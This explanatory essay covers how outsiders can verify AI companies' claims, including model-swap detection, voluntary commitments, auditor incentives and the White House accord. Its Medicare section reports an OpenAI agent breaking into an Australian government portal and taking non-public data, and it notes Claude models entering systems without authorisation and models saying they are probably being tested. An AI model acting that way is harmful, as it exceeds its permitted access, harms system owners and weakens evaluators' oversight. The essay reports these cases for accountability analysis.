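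AI providers sometimes substitute one model for another for reasons unrelated to fraud. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that professional model testers have had overloaded providers switch to quantized or weaker models without telling them. If the model changes partway through a safety test, the results are weak evidence about either model.

One way to detect a swap is to calculate how likely the advertised model was to write the answer that the provider returned. Someone with their own copy of the model can do this because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the model would hardly ever have written that answer, the provider may have used a different one.

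Model substitution is harder to detect when a provider swaps only some of the answers. If it sends 5 percent of requests to a cheaper model, a tester who asks 100 questions has a 99.4 percent chance of getting at least one substituted answer. But the tester doesn't know which answers were substituted, and an odd answer isn't proof, because the genuine model sometimes gives odd answers too. If the provider swaps only 0.5 percent, the chance of getting at least one substituted answer falls to 39 percent.

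Honest providers also run the same model in different ways. They may change its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words, or add hidden instructions to every question. A careless test would mistake these changes for fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a way to tell the two apart. Changing the settings makes all the answers somewhat more or less typical of the model, while using another model for some questions leaves most answers as they were and makes a few very unusual. The method therefore allows for any general shift, then examines the most unusual answers. In tests on real providers and on artificial mixtures of models, it detected low rates of substitution with few questions and kept false alarms under control.

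A tester needs a trustworthy copy of the advertised model to make this calculation. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of a model with public weights. If the developer keeps the weights private, a tester can only compare the model's answers with earlier ones. Brundage and colleagues mention a tool, stampr-AI, that does this by recording a model's "fingerprint". A changed fingerprint shows that something is different, but not whether the developer has improved the model, made it cheaper to run or replaced it.

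Cai and colleagues also consider a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the model it advertises, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test. One possible remedy they discuss is the trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that can produce a signed statement of which software is running inside it. A customer could then check the signature instead of guessing from the answers which model is running. But the provider has to agree to install the system, which may slow the model down. A provider that refuses isn't necessarily cheating, just as a photograph without a signature isn't necessarily fake when most genuine photographs don't have one.

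### Promises that anyone can look up

Outsiders can check written promises without special access. In July 2023 and the following months, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

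These grades measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. A promise with a date is easier to judge. In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework and promised to revise it within three months. In May the Midas Project, a group that tracks such commitments, pointed out that xAI had missed the deadline. xAI published the revised version in August.

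One reader caught xAI missing its deadline just by checking the date. The evidence was beyond dispute, but the company faced no formal penalty. Because companies write their own promises, they can also avoid getting caught by promising little or by changing a promise before they break it. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most companies had not made claims specific enough for anyone to verify. The companies' safety policies often set a very high bar for what counts as an unacceptable risk and were vague about how well their safeguards worked.

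### The Medicare breach

Reading a company's documents won't reveal what the company left out of them. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

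OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the safeguards its public models usually have. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way into the Medicare portal between four and five in the morning and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, after going back over what Information Age describes as billions of test and training runs. The company didn't tell anyone in Australia for another 29 days. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office heard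 about the break-in on 19 September, three months after it happened.

The public learned of the Medicare portal hack on 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's announcement, and *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the delay. According to the headline of *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026), the agent may also have compromised three other government systems.

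OpenAI found and reported the breach itself. Services Australia had the best chance of noticing it independently, since the agent had run commands on its server and left a small test file there, but nobody at the agency raised the alarm in almost three months. If OpenAI had not searched its records, or had kept the result to itself, the Australian government might never have found out. Journalists and watchdogs could not have caught OpenAI in a lie, because until September it had said nothing about the incident that they could check.

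OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. The company offered to show its evidence to the agency's security staff. Everyone else had to rely on what those two organisations told them.

The number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of how safe it is, because a company that searches billions of records will find more to report than one that never looks. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta has also disclosed an incident during testing. If governments and customers punish companies mainly for what they admit, companies have a reason to look less carefully. The Australian government complained about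 the delay as well as the breach, which at least gives companies a reason to report the next one sooner.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An outside auditor can look for problems that a company hasn't announced. But in most industries companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may lower their standards for the sake of the fee, as some food safety auditors do. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, where auditors failed to stop accounting fraud, as examples of what can happen when an auditor depends on a few large clients. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so their auditors could easily become just as dependent.

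An auditor who deliberately leaves out a serious finding is also a faker, so the deterrence condition applies to her. Suppose an honest report would cost her a client worth $5 million in future fees, and the chance that anyone discovers the omission is 2 percent. Hiding the finding pays on average unless discovery would cost her more than 49 times those fees, or $245 million. If somebody else repeated enough of her work to raise the chance of discovery to 20 percent, a loss of $20 million would deter her. If her future work didn't depend on the client, she would have no financial reason to hide anything.

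Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested both remedies in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that might pollute heavily had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

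- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Independent engineers went back to some of the factories, also chosen at random, and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors who had reported more accurately earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit whatever the true level was. They reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeated measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as complying when it wasn't.

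The factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Like Olken's audits of village roads, this is direct evidence of deterrence. The experiment shows that auditors who had been reporting false readings could report honestly when their incentives changed. Because the rules were introduced together, it can't show exactly how much each one contributed.

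Copying all of this for AI would be difficult. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading with standard equipment and compare it with a legal limit. AI model auditors have no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues report that these auditors use different methods and often don't spell out what counts as passing. Two honest auditors might therefore disagree, and someone back-checking their work could not easily tell an honest mistake from a favour to the client.

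Random assignment also requires many auditors who can do the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety testing of the most advanced AI. Many of their organisations specialise: Apollo Research mainly tests whether models deceive people, and SecureBio studies biological risks. Paying auditors from a common fund would be easier to arrange than random assignment, since six of the largest developers have already agreed to hire some auditors.

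### Who picks the auditors and what they may see

Those six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord is one of several arrangements, in force or proposed, for outsiders to check a developer's work. The table compares it with the European Commission's powers, the tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

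| Arrangement | Who picks the verifier | What the verifier may see | Who learns the result | What a bad finding costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty, but the board should see that the company fixes the problem |
| European Commission | The Commission | Documents, the model and, if necessary, its source code | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or limits on selling the model |
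| UK AI Security Institute | The institute and the company, by agreement | Varies, sometimes including the model's written reasoning and internal documents | The company, and the public in part | Whatever the company decides to do about it |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | The company, under rules against shopping around for a lenient auditor | Non-public information in proportion to the level of assurance, including staff interviews | The board in full, sometimes regulators, and the public in summary | Possible loss of customers, insurance or government contracts |

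Under the White House accord, each company sets up its own controls and has an internal team check them, an outside auditor assess whether they work, and an independent board committee oversee the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

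The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have now agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, but have set no date for finishing the audits. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company adopts the standards the auditor is supposed to apply.

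Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to audit them, or agree on an audit so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Customers might still take a favourable report to mean that the whole system was safe. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is still valid.

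Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, without needing an invitation from the developer. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer just for refusing access. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Of the arrangements in the table, this is the closest to the Gujarat rules, because the company neither picks the verifier nor decides what happens after a bad finding.

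But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so lawyers could argue about whether it applies to an internal agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal. Developers can also follow a voluntary code of practice, which requires outside evaluations only if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues noted at the end of 2025 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it.

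When Brundage and colleagues wrote, the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than any of the private testing groups. Its tests before release, like those of its American counterpart, found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is the most useful kind of correction because it happens before the public can use the model. But developers give the institute access voluntarily, and it can't stop a release. Testers who rely on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to publish findings that could lose them access to its next model. Even with good access, testers may not see a model's normal behaviour, because some models' output during tests includes statements that they are probably being tested.

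Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which the best outside reviews had reached by the end of 2025, auditors still take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the second, auditors get more access and check more for themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do audits at the top two levels.

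To keep auditors independent, the proposal would make them disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the companies they audit. A separate body would audit the auditors and could take away their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Insurers could hire them, for example, or a regulator could pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI, so they too have an interest in more auditing, but much of the paper is about how audits go wrong.

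### Why companies limit access

Developers have good reasons not to show everything to everyone. The details of how they train a model are trade secrets, valuable to competitors. A stolen copy of the weights would let the thief run the model without its safeguards, and each additional person with access makes theft a little easier. A full description of the safeguards would help people get around them. Some companies already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons, because those details could help an attacker.

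These reasons justify controlling access, but not refusing it to everyone outside the company. As Brundage and colleagues point out, companies regularly show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. An auditor of AI could likewise read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. In practice, most outside testers get only what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, which lets them ask a model questions and read its answers, like any customer. They rarely have more than a few weeks, and sometimes they have only days. Some companies won't rule out training on the test questions, which could spoil the test for the next model.

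Companies can also use secrecy to hide things that are merely embarrassing, and an outsider who sees only blacked-out pages can't tell whether they have. In one case, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read the full version of a developer's safety document and could then say publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. This meant the public didn't have to rely on the company's word that the cuts were justified, even though it couldn't see what had been cut.

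Researchers who test a released product through an ordinary account don't need the company to choose them, and the company can't easily single them out for better treatment. But they may have to break its terms of use, for example by trying to get a model to help with a crime. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who do this in good faith and follow accepted practices. This protection would bring in verifiers whom no company had picked, but only for models the public can already use.
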